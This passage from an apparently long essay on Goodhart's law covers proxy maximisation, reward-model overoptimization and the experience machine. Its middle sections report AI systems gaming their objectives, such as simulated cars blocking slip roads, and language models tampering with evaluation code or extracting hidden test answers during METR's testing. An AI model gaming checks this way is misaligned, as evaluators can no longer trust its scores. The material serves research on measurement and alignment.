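2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with x and y both at least 0.

The exponents make each further unit of a feature cost twice as much as the one before. The best state is therefore an even split, where 2^x and 2^y are both 10, and x and y are both about 3.32. Now suppose that beauty is hard to measure, so somebody builds a machine that maximises x alone. As y falls, the highest possible x changes like this:

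| Beauty (y) | Highest possible happiness (x) | True value (x + y) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The machine ends in the bottom row, at about (4.25, 0). Whether that is a disaster depends on where the world started. A world that started at (3, 3), with a true value of 6, has lost more than a quarter of that value, while one that started at (2, 2), with a true value of 4, has gained a little, even though all the beauty is gone.

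If beauty could go below zero, the machine could continue past the bottom row. With a floor of −10 instead of 0, it could raise x from 4.25 to 4.32 by giving up 10 units of beauty, and true value would drop to about −5.7. The proxy hardly moves during the worst of the damage, so someone who watched only the proxy would think the machine was making slow but steady progress.

In place of compactness, Neth proposes two conditions:

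- **Minimal Balance.** In every state with the highest true value, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its floor.
- **Actual Balance.** At least one missing feature is above its floor today, and any possible state in which that feature is at its floor is worse than today.

If Minimal Balance holds, maximising the proxy can't produce the best outcome. If Actual Balance holds, it eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. The example satisfies Minimal Balance, because the best state contains plenty of beauty. It satisfies Actual Balance if the world starts at (3, 3), since no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but not if it starts at (2, 2).

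Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. On the website with a starting value of 16, gains elsewhere could make up for losing diversity or well-being alone, so the condition fails, yet losing both leaves the site worse off. Minimal Balance and Actual Balance both assume little about what true value is. Minimal Balance needs only a best state or states, and Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states, though people's values may not provide even that.

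Neth argues that Actual Balance is usually plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. A university department that counts publications can probably do more good by publishing somewhat more papers of slightly less significance each. But if all its papers were insignificant, the department would be worse than it is now, however many it published. The school in the first section is similar. This reasoning applies much less to people whose present situation is terrible. In a famine, maximising calories and ignoring everything else could well leave people better off, at least until they had enough to eat.

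A defender who answers "any value would look bad at that extreme" is claiming that something like Actual Balance holds for every value, which is false. A critic has to name what the stated value leaves out and explain why losing it would outweigh the gains. That is easy for energy capture, which leaves out the happiness of whoever uses the energy. It is harder for a value that was meant to be complete, such as the total utilitarian's sum of well-being, because the theorem doesn't apply if nothing is left out.

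Neth applies the result to effective altruism and cost-benefit analysis, because the metrics used in both are proxies. Making decisions by maximising a fixed metric is then often self-defeating in the long run. That seems right about the metrics, but an effective altruist can agree and change the metric, because the movement aims to do the most good and doesn't have to define good by the metric it currently uses.

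*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves, for a different definition of a proxy, that any gap between the proxy and human values, however small, allows a catastrophic proxy to exist. But the proof constructs its catastrophic proxy specially for the purpose, and the paper adds that the most natural proxies should be well aligned when the requirements on a proxy are strict.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a natural way for a small error to do a lot of damage. An agent has to pass through an instrumental goal to reach a terminal one, and its designers mistakenly give it a small reward for being at the instrumental goal. Suppose each step at the instrumental goal gives a reward of 5, while reaching the terminal goal gives 100 but leaves the agent waiting about 1,000 steps for another chance. Pursuing the terminal goal then yields only about 0.1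 per step, so the agent stays at the instrumental goal for ever. A person who makes money in order to do good, but also gets a little satisfaction from the money itself, may have the same problem.

### Errors in the measure, and why heavy tails matter

Some proxies fail because they contain errors, even if nobody deliberately left anything out. In the first section, the measure was the goal plus noise, M = G + N, and with normal (bell-shaped) noise a higher score always predicted a higher goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the same equation but try other kinds of noise. They ask whether the measure and the goal still rise together among the highest-scoring options. They call it a weak Goodhart's law if the connection fades to nothing, which makes pushing the measure further useless, and a strong one if the connection becomes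 negative, which makes pushing further harmful.

The answer depends mainly on how quickly extreme values become rare. Human height is light-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare so quickly that nobody is twice as tall as the average adult. Wealth is heavy-tailed, and a few people have many thousands of times the average. Under a power law, the standard heavy-tailed pattern, each doubling in size makes a value rarer by only a fixed factor, so enormous values still occur.

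A hypothetical employer tests a large number of job applicants whose true ability lies between 0 and 1. The test adds a heavy-tailed error to each applicant's ability, and the employer interviews only those who score at least 10. An applicant with no ability needs an error of at least 10 to get an interview, and one with perfect ability needs at least 9. When errors follow a power law, those above a higher threshold also exceed it by more on average. With one of the power laws that El-Mhamdi and Hoang use, interviewees with no ability score 16.7 on average and those with perfect ability score 16. Among interviewees, a higher score is therefore slight evidence of lower ability.

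As the employer raises the bar further, the average ability of the people who pass it falls, but only to the average of all the applicants. At that point the test works no better than choosing at random, so even the strong form of the law doesn't lead to ruin here. To produce ruin, El-Mhamdi and Hoang had to make the errors depend on the goal, with the heaviest tails on the worst options. In the case they constructed, the expected value of the goal falls without limit as the measure rises, although the error averages zero and has the same variance for every option.

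If the goal instead has a heavier tail than the error, an extreme score most likely comes from an extreme value of the goal, and the measure becomes almost perfect among the top scorers. This might be true when an imperfect early sales figure is used to find best-selling novels, because a few books sell far more than the rest.

For the dangerous cases, their rough rule is that an employer using a test with a correlation of 0.9 between score and ability should take at least the top 49%. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is about 14%, and to pick the top 1% safely the correlation would have to be 0.99995. A correlation of 0.9 would already be excellent for most tests of people, so the rule would forbid a lot of ordinary selection if errors were usually that heavy-tailed, which has to be judged case by case.

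El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a website whose recommendations gradually change a user's tastes. Its designers tested 100,000 versions of the recommendation rule but underestimated how easily the tastes would shift. The correlation between test scores and real scores was 0.8. The best version had a real score of 56,539, while the version that scored highest on the test had a real score of 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't claim that this is compelling evidence about actual websites, but it shows how a proxy that correlates well with the real result across all the options can fail badly on the one that a maximiser picks.

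Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that errors are independent of the goal, and they define the forms of the law by what happens to the goal itself:

| Form | What happens to the goal as the measure goes up | A case where it happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | It reaches its maximum, and the measure stays informative | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed error |
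| Benign | It reaches its maximum, though the measure becomes less and less informative | Normal goal and normal error |
| Weak | It stays below its maximum | Light-tailed goal, independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | It falls to its minimum | Light-tailed goal, with the largest errors on the worst options |

This definition of "strong" is stricter than the one from 2024, under which the job applicants were an example of the strong law. They count as weak here because their average ability never goes to zero. The benign form matters most for arguments from extremes. In that form, the measure "ceases to be a good measure", as Strathern says, but pushing it as far as possible still gives people as much of the goal as they could want. So a defender who quotes Strathern hasn't yet shown that anything would go wrong.

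The new paper also reports that lighter tails can be worse. In its strong case, the options with the lowest goal values tend to have the largest errors. With one setting of the tail, raising the cut-off tenfold eventually reduces the expected goal value by a factor of 100. With a lighter tail, it falls by a factor of 1,000, because errors that large then come almost exclusively from the worst options. So we need to know which options tend to have the largest errors, as well as whether the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed.

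### Experiments with reward models

The best-known measurements come from training chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the answer they prefer from each of many pairs. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and serves as a proxy for what people like. The chatbot then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens as a chatbot is optimised harder against this proxy. Asking people at every stage would have been very expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) instead, and called its rating the gold score. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large one, holding back a tenth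 for checking. Then they optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against the small reward models and tracked both the small models' scores and the gold score.

At first both scores rose. Later the proxy score went on rising while the gold score fell. In one method, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite, and here the gold score closely followed the formula

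gold score = d × (α − β × d),

where d is a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original behaviour, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. This has the same shape as the invented formula G = M − M²/10 in the first section, with d in place of M. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula after choosing among up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict correctly what would happen with up to 60,000.

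Bigger reward models and more comparisons gave better results and less harm. A larger language model made little difference to when the decline began, since the models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance from where they had started. Gao and colleagues note that normally distributed noise alone can't explain the decline, because the gold score would have kept rising. The cause was either heavier-tailed noise or one of the other mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant describe.

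*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in later methods, which train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard, and the results fitted the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. The decline remained after correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers.

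Both studies used an AI model as the final judge, so they measured the gap between two programs and are only indirect evidence of what people want. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) tested a wider range of tasks, several of which have a true reward that is easier to understand. It defines a proxy as something that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary way of behaving, called the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when maximising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy did.

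In one task, Laidlaw and colleagues simulated traffic in which a few self-driving cars shared the road with human drivers. The true aim was to shorten everyone's journey, and the proxy was average speed. In ordinary traffic, journeys get shorter as average speed rises. But when trained to maximise average speed, the self-driving cars learned to block the slip roads onto the motorway. Traffic already on the motorway moved quickly, while everyone stuck behind the blockage waited indefinitely.

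The other tasks were setting lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, giving insulin to simulated patients with diabetes, training a chatbot, and watering tomatoes in a small grid world. The insulin proxy put too much weight on saving money. The tomato-watering robot could stand in a sprinkler, where all the plants appeared to be watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher (or less negative) numbers are better.

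| Task | Base policy | Proxy maximised freely | Proxy with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Free maximisation was worse than ordinary behaviour on all five tasks, and on traffic the loss was about 25 times as large. These results don't show that proxies always fail, since Laidlaw and colleagues picked four of the tasks because something was likely to go wrong in them. Three came from an earlier study of reward hacking, and the fourth, the tomato problem, came from a set of AI safety tests.

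In the last column, the program still maximised the proxy but was penalised for straying from the base policy, and on every task it did better than the base policy by the true measure. The same proxies that did such damage at the extreme were useful when the program pursued them more gently. These figures are for the best penalty strength that Laidlaw and colleagues tried, so they somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, since a designer who can't measure the true reward can't be sure of finding that strength.

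### Shortcuts and cheating by language models

More recent evidence comes from language models that carry out long tasks with software tools. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check, inferring the answer from leftover information, or tampering with the code that evaluates the work. Exploitation rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and tended to be higher in models whose later training relied more on reinforcement learning. In 72% of these exploits, the model had written out a reason for taking the shortcut, often presenting it as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

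Simple changes that made the shortcuts harder to use cut the rate of cheating by 87.7% without making the models less successful at the tasks. However, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. A model's good behaviour when it can find an honest solution may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do when it can't.

A test in June 2026 shows how cheating affects a measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to find the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test used over 100 coding tasks, which would take people from a few minutes to a whole day. The model cheated more than any other public model that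 METR had tested in the same way. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and on another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gave over 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR doesn't treat any of these numbers as a robust measurement. It judged from other results and the general trend that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its best rivals.

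The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest for the same model doing the same tasks. If someone had told the model to get the best score and counted everything that passed, the score would have been a very poor measure of how well it could program. This is the kind of failure Goodhart and Strathern wrote about. Nobody was harmed, and a high score on a coding test is much less serious than the ruined worlds in arguments from extremes. METR also thinks that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

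### Stopping early

If a proxy does good at first and harm later, the obvious remedy is to stop in between. Neth describes a cautious version in which people build the best proxy they can, let the machine work on it, stop when things start to get worse, and then look for a better proxy. They only need to notice whether true value is rising or falling, not measure it. In the example with happiness and beauty, a machine that began at (3, 3) could raise happiness to 3.58 without changing beauty. Stopping it there would give a true value of 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64.

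Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a related plan in which people keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals, people choose the features that currently matter most and least relative to the resources they take, and the machine trades one off against the other while leaving everything else alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under their assumptions, this leads to the best possible state. Neth objects that the plan requires people to be able to measure any feature that might matter, in which case they would hardly need a proxy.

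Early stopping requires less, but people still have to know when to stop, and the machine has to let them switch it off. Knowing when to stop is hard because the damage may show up years after the decision that caused it, things may be getting worse for an unrelated reason, or good luck elsewhere may hide the harm a proxy is doing. The experiments suggest that early stopping can work when someone has a separate way of checking. Gao and colleagues found that the usual penalty for moving away from a chatbot's original behaviour worked much like early stopping. It kept the chatbot from going as far past the peak but didn't make the peak any higher.

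The politician in the first section who said "within reason" was promising to stop early. The promise is meaningful if he can name the signs that would make him stop, such as pupils doing badly on an unfamiliar test or leaving school unable to write a letter. Those signs also show what he wants besides higher scores, so a critic who asks about them will learn more than one who only describes the nightmare school.

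### When the extreme is a forecast

People who say they value growth or happiness nearly always stop pursuing them at some point, because they get tired, run out of money, meet opposition or notice that something else they care about is suffering. The unlimited case is therefore a thought experiment for them. A powerful machine with a fixed objective might face none of these limits. If the objective left out something that satisfies Actual Balance, and nobody could stop or correct the machine, the bad ending would be the expected result of switching it on, so Leahy's defenders were right to treat the extreme as a prediction for this kind of machine.

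This prediction depends on several conditions, though, which today's systems don't clearly meet. Neth notes that philosophers disagree about whether AI systems maximise anything in the required sense. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the model that took shortcuts most often did so in about one case in seven, which doesn't look like the single-minded pursuit of a score. But Neth expects developers to apply more optimisation as computing power grows. A proxy that fails also does far more harm in a system used worldwide than when one person follows it.

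Where the conditions hold, the prediction is a reason not to give a machine that objective as worded. The person who wrote it may have left something out, so the prediction is much weaker evidence against them, unless they also want the process to run with nobody able to stop it.

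## Happiness pushed to its limit, and whether a value can be a proxy

The researchers who simulated self-driving cars had written the true aim into their program, so they could see when average speed stopped tracking it, but nobody has written down the true aim behind a person's values. If someone says that happiness is what makes a life good, happiness may be a proxy for something else, as average speed was, or it may be what he actually cares about. Philosophers have argued about happiness pushed to its limit for half a century, and since 2010 several of them have run experiments on what people would choose in such cases.

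### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagines a machine that can give you any experience you want. Neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you think and feel you are writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. Nozick asks whether you should plug in for life, and he expects most people to refuse.

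Nozick was arguing against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. A hedonist should find the machine very attractive, since it offers more pleasure than almost any real life. Nozick makes pleasure as high as it can go and removes the novel and the friend, leaving only the feeling of having them. If you still object to the result, you seem to care about something besides the feeling.

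Nozick tried to rule out the easy reasons for refusing to enter the experience machine. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay behind and look after them. In his 1989 version, friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and once inside you don't remember having entered. The question is only what would be good for you. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out, even someone who wanted the greatest total happiness might stay outside, because he could do more good by persuading two other people to go in.

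The fact that most people would refuse doesn't by itself show that hedonism is false. Most people value money, but it doesn't follow that money is good in itself. The encyclopedia therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Many people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for them. This inference works only if nothing else better explains why people refuse.

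### What people chose

Felipe De Brigard reversed the story in a study published in 2010. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates to imagine that a stranger comes to the door, tells them their whole life so far has been a computer program, and offers to unplug them. When he said nothing about what real life was like, 54% wanted to return to it. When he said their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 13% did. When he said they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did.

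The philosopher Dan Weijers (2018) reports in *Experience Machine Experiments* that each version had 24 students, so these percentages stand for 13, 3 and 12 people. The results for the unknown life and the life in Monaco differ by one student.

De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they have known, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call an irrational preference for things to stay as they are status quo bias. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) describes a study in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about 10% took the chance to swap. In another study, researchers offered two groups of electricity customers the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of each group preferred the combination marked as their current one, and only 6% preferred the other group's. If people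 prefer to keep a mug they have just been given, they may well prefer to keep the life they have. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still defends this explanation, along with people's dislike of risk.

But the philosopher Basil Smith objected in 2011 that, in the reversed story, anyone who leaves the machine also loses everybody they know. De Brigard's students may have been thinking of their families, which isn't irrational.

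Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to design a fairer test. He gave students in four first-year classes one of seven versions of the story. With Nozick's own version, 66 of 79 students chose reality, so about 16% would have plugged in. In the version he thought fairest, a stranger named Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and has had nearly all his best experiences there. Of the 77 students who read it, about 55% said Boris should choose the machine.

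Weijers's other versions show where the change came from. Removing distractions from Nozick's story added about 16 percentage points to the share choosing the machine. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself added another 12, and dividing the stranger's past between the machine and reality added 12 more. This last change deals most directly with the status quo, and it accounts for less than a third of the total increase.

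About a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that the story excludes, such as a fear that it would malfunction. Weijers also counted students who found the machine "scary or unnatural" as biased. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reasonably objects, because the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing it.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, noticed that Boris was choosing between a very enjoyable fake life and a much duller real one. Someone who values both reality and pleasure could still choose the machine for him because the difference in pleasure was so large. So Rowland rewrote the story to make the two lives equally happy and equally long. Of the 81 people recruited online to read it, 73 said Boris should choose the real life.

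Rowland didn't offer the answer "it makes no difference", which a hedonist would want to give. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a mistake that severely undermines the study. But Rowland asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that the two lives were equally good. People who didn't care would also have split roughly evenly between the two boxes. A more serious problem is that choosing the real life in this version doesn't require giving up any pleasure, so even someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should choose it, in case he is wrong. The result is good evidence that most people give reality *some* weight, but it doesn't show how much.

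In his 2018 study of relationships, Weijers offered 140 Americans a machine with improved copies of everyone they liked, and 42% said accepting would be best for them. He told another 101 people that their family and friends had all moved into machines of their own, and 68% of them said accepting would be best.

| Study | Choice | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or go to an undescribed reality | 24 | 46% |
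| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or go to prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or be a rich artist in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers (2013) | Nozick's machine | 79 | 16% |
| Weijers (2013) | Machine for a stranger who has lived in both, with more pleasure inside | 77 | 55% |
| Rowland | Machine for a stranger, with equal pleasure inside and out | 81 | 10% |
| Weijers (2018) | Machine with copies of friends and family | 140 | 42% |
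| Weijers (2018) | The same, after friends and family have entered their own machines | 101 | 68% |

The last two rows help hedonists less than they seem to. If only feelings mattered, the improved copies would have been good enough from the start. People who stayed out for the sake of their real friends put something ahead of how life feels. Some may have been thinking of their duties, however, even though Weijers told them to ignore the effects on others.

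Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, reports that hedonists have used experiments on Nozick's experience machine to deny that there is any widespread intuition against hedonism. This goes too far, because although the share choosing the machine ranges from 10% to 87%, much of the variation follows things people can sensibly care about, such as how bad the real life is and who is in it. Most people seem to value both pleasure and reality and to trade one against the other. Nozick's machine is still a reason to doubt hedonism, but a much weaker one than the decisive refutation textbooks used to present.

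### How far to trust a reaction to an extreme case

Weijers suggests that people ignore the rules of a thought experiment because their intuitions come from a fast, unconscious comparison between the new case and their past experiences. Nobody has used a machine that never fails, so we fill in the missing details from real machines. When a philosopher tells us to leave out some feature of ordinary life, we can repeat the instruction and still react as if the feature were there.

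Philosophical training doesn't help much. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr (2018) presented several versions of the thought experiment to philosophers and to other people, and the philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others had imagined the case incorrectly in some way. One philosopher said they could not ignore "my husband and son", although the scenario had already accounted for them.

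The wording can also change what people are judging. The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that 29% of people would accept an experience machine, while 53% would accept a pill that changes only their feelings. More people might accept the pill because taking a pill is familiar, or because it leaves them in contact with reality.

Arguments from extremes nearly always depend on a reaction to something nobody has experienced. If a critic describes a world of perfectly contented people in tanks, his listeners may picture prisoners and be horrified by something he didn't describe. A defender of the philosophy can't dismiss their horror just because of this, since a judgment with a biased cause may still be correct.

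### Where notions of happiness part ways

People who have always agreed about who is happy can disagree completely about the machine. Scott Alexander's blog post *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) offers an explanation that starts with surveys. Scandinavian countries come out happiest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotion, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is. Yet the word "happiness" still means something, since everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in constant pain.

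Alexander suggests that children learn the word "happy" from clear examples like the millionaire and the prisoner. The millionaire has both more positive emotion and more satisfaction with life, so a child can't learn from the comparison which of the two "happy" refers to. Two people can learn slightly different concepts and not notice until they are asked to compare Finland with Costa Rica. In Alexander's illustration, both people put Costa Rica above North Korea, but one gives Finland 5 and Costa Rica 4, while the other gives Finland 4.5 and Costa Rica 5.

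Alexander thinks the same is true of moral theories. A utilitarian, a religious believer and someone who lives by strict rules all agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But if they take their theories far enough, he says, the utilitarian should fill the universe with "rats on heroin", while the believer should spend all his time singing praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares the theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it doesn't matter which line you take, but after that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

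Alexander notices that his statistical comparison doesn't fit this case. The person with the strongest arm usually has a good grip too, even if it isn't the best. But the believer would find a universe of drugged rats abominable, not just second best. The graph of arm and grip strength shows the mild, regressional kind of failure, so it isn't evidence for Alexander's claim about morality, which concerns the extremal kind.

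Alexander concludes that "any moral rule followed to infinity will diverge" from much of what we mean by morality. Leahy's critic made nearly the same point in defence of Verdon. But the train analogy doesn't prove it. If several lines end in different towns, at most one takes you where you want to go, but one might. Alexander thinks none does because his own idea of morality is to follow all the lines at once, so every terminus feels wrong to him. Many people probably feel the same, but a convinced utilitarian may not. Alexander says the problem arises only for those who, like him, think morality depends on our own conception of it.

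### Do positive emotion and meaning go together?

*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* disputes that the ingredients of happiness go together in the first place. A very meaningful life may consist of fighting terrible difficulties for an important goal. The reply quotes the head of a start-up who finds the pressure almost unbearable and is more passionate about his work than he had thought possible, and a veteran who admits that he loved the Vietnam War. On these examples, more meaning goes with *less* positive emotion. When the reply adds other examples, the pattern disappears. It argues that nobody can survey every way of living, so people draw the diagram that suits their story.

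This is a fair objection to the diagram. Alexander's surveys show that different countries top different lists, which could happen whether positive emotion and meaning rise together, trade off or are unrelated. If they trade off, people can disagree about happiness far from the extremes, as a couple might when deciding whether to have a third child.

But the objection doesn't refute Alexander's account of how we learn the word, which requires only that the examples people learn from, such as the millionaire and the prisoner, fit several concepts at once. They can do so even if positive emotion and meaning are unrelated across the whole population. The objection is a bigger problem for his picture of morality, in which he says that ordinary cases are mostly uncontroversial. Eating meat and abortion are ordinary cases, and moral theories have long disagreed about them.

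### Happiness as a rough summary

Suppose a man says only happiness matters, then refuses to enter the machine. He may have been summarising his considered judgments, the ones he would keep after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over. If so, happiness is a proxy, in the ordinary sense, for those judgments. His refusal shows that his summary was wrong, just as an unfamiliar test can show that high marks didn't come from learning. The critic has refuted the man's statement but not his values, and the man should look for a better statement, perhaps "happiness in a life that is really happening".

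This answer fits how people usually talk about their values, and it makes arguments from extremes useful even to the person they are used against. But it works only if the considered judgments exist and are reasonably definite. Alexander's readers argued about this. One asked how he could feel disgust at two opposite versions of utilitarianism if he had no real moral system, since something must be producing the disgust. Another answered that a first reaction isn't yet a moral judgment. Someone may mind the killing of cute animals more than ugly ones and decide on reflection that cuteness shouldn't count. A person's reactions can be strong without forming a system, and he may reflect on some cases for years without reaching a verdict.

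The machine experiments give this second reader some support. About 16% chose the machine in one version and 55% in another, and it isn't obvious which version reflects people's considered judgment. Weijers would choose the version with fewer distractions, while Rowland would equalise the pleasure first. Both approaches are reasonable, and they lead to different majorities.

### Happiness as the value itself

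The man might instead enter the machine gladly. One of Alexander's readers wrote that he cared only about his own qualia, meaning what his experiences feel like. If that is true of him, pleasant experience isn't a proxy for anything, so Goodhart's law gives him no grounds to reject endless pleasure in a tank. He has no wish to reject it, because it follows from his values.

Philosophers usually treat the experience machine as a case where someone has pleasure without what really matters. The hedonist can reply that contact with reality is the proxy. In ordinary life, people with false beliefs get hurt and people with imaginary friends get lonely, so we learned to care about the truth because it usually led to pleasure. On this view, the machine is an extreme case where that link fails, and our attachment to reality misleads us. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein made a related argument in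 2000, claiming that our desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire to stay out of the machine.

So the same refusal can support two opposite accounts of which value is the proxy. Verdon offers a third, in which pleasure is a proxy for survival. But where a value came from doesn't settle what people value now, and that objection applies to all three accounts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Silverstein has to assume that people who knowingly turn down pleasure unconsciously desire it, and he has no independent evidence for this.

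The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined a businessman who dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In one version he is right, and in the other they have all been deceiving him for their own gain. A hedonist must say that the two lives were equally good for him. Someone can sincerely accept this, and then the disagreement is about what is good, not about how either side worded its view.

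### When there is no settled target

A third possibility is that there is no fact about what the man's word "happiness" was standing in for. Another commenter on Alexander's post recalls a thought experiment about a simple robot that pictures the world as a flat grid of coloured cells. It gives blue cells a negative value and shoots at them because it expects this to change their colour. Since the world isn't a flat grid, we could say that the robot really wants fewer blue objects, fewer things that look blue to its camera, or a picture with no blue in it. In its usual surroundings these goals coincide, and nothing inside the robot settles which one it has. The commenter then asks what you would care about if you valued the total amount of happiness in the universe and it turned out that no such quantity existed.

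Schmer-Galunder's *Culture in the Code* (2026) argues from anthropology that values emerge through social practice and are not fixed properties that an observer can extract. She retells Clifford Geertz's account of cockfights in Bali, where men bet large parts of a year's income at even odds on a bird that is clearly outmatched. An observer who inferred their values from the bets would think they were bad at making money, when they were showing loyalty and saving face. The example is a good warning against inferring values from behaviour, but it doesn't show that the men had no values to infer, because Geertz did work out what the bets were for.

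In a series of posts called Reducing Goodhart, the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner argues that humans have no unique set of true values. The values we attribute to a person depend on how we model that person, and there are several reasonable models. This is a problem for the usual explanation of Goodhart's law, which contrasts a proxy with someone's true values. We can still talk about proxies failing, but only by comparing one reasonable account of a person's values with the others.

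Calling happiness a proxy then has a more modest meaning. It means that happiness agrees with the other reasonable accounts of what a person values in familiar cases, but differs from them in some cases beyond those. The extreme case shows that the man has left the range in which he had clear values, but not which account was right. Another of Alexander's readers concludes that anyone who offers a morality should also describe the worlds in which it works.

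People sometimes have to choose outside that range. One suggestion in the same discussion is to score each option under every reasonable account, using a common scale, and choose the option whose *lowest* score is highest. With Alexander's numbers, Finland scores 5 and 4.5, and Costa Rica scores 4 and 5. The rule chooses Finland because its lowest score is 4.5 and Costa Rica's is 4. The rule would also reject a universe of drugged rats as long as it scored very low on at least one account. But the result depends heavily on who chooses the accounts, and the rule needs a common scale, which people lack when they compare a utilitarian's values with a believer's.

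### A proxy that gets better when pushed

Leahy's critic assumed that a stated value fails at the extreme because it is a proxy. *The reverse Goodhart problem*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, shows that this doesn't follow. Armstrong separates two claims. The first is that maximising a proxy gets you less of your true goal than maximising the goal itself, which is trivially true. The second is that pushing the proxy hard enough makes the true goal *fall*, which is true only for some goals and proxies.

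To prove it, he takes any pair in which the second claim holds, with proxy U and true goal V, and defines a new goal

V′ = 2U − V.

Whenever V falls short of the proxy, V′ exceeds it by the same amount. In the first section's example, the measure was M and the goal was M − M²/10, so the mirror-image goal is 2M − (M − M²/10), which is M + M²/10.

| Measured score (M) | Goal M − M²/10 | Mirror-image goal M + M²/10 |
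|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 20 | −20 | 60 |

Pushing the measure to 20 is disastrous for one goal and very good for the other, even though it seems an equally good proxy for both when judged only on scores between 0 and 1.

Armstrong's readers complained that this was cheating, because he had built the second, mirror-image goal out of the proxy. If the proxy is a country's GDP (its total economic output) and the goal is human flourishing, the second goal is "twice GDP minus human flourishing", which nobody has ever wanted. One reader compared this to shooting first and drawing the bullseye afterwards. Another tried to restate Goodhart's law so that it would survive, saying that if two things go together in familiar conditions, that alone is no reason to expect them to go together in very unfamiliar ones. On this version, someone who pushes the proxy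 far enough should expect the goal to fall back to its average, unless there is a separate reason for the two to stay connected.

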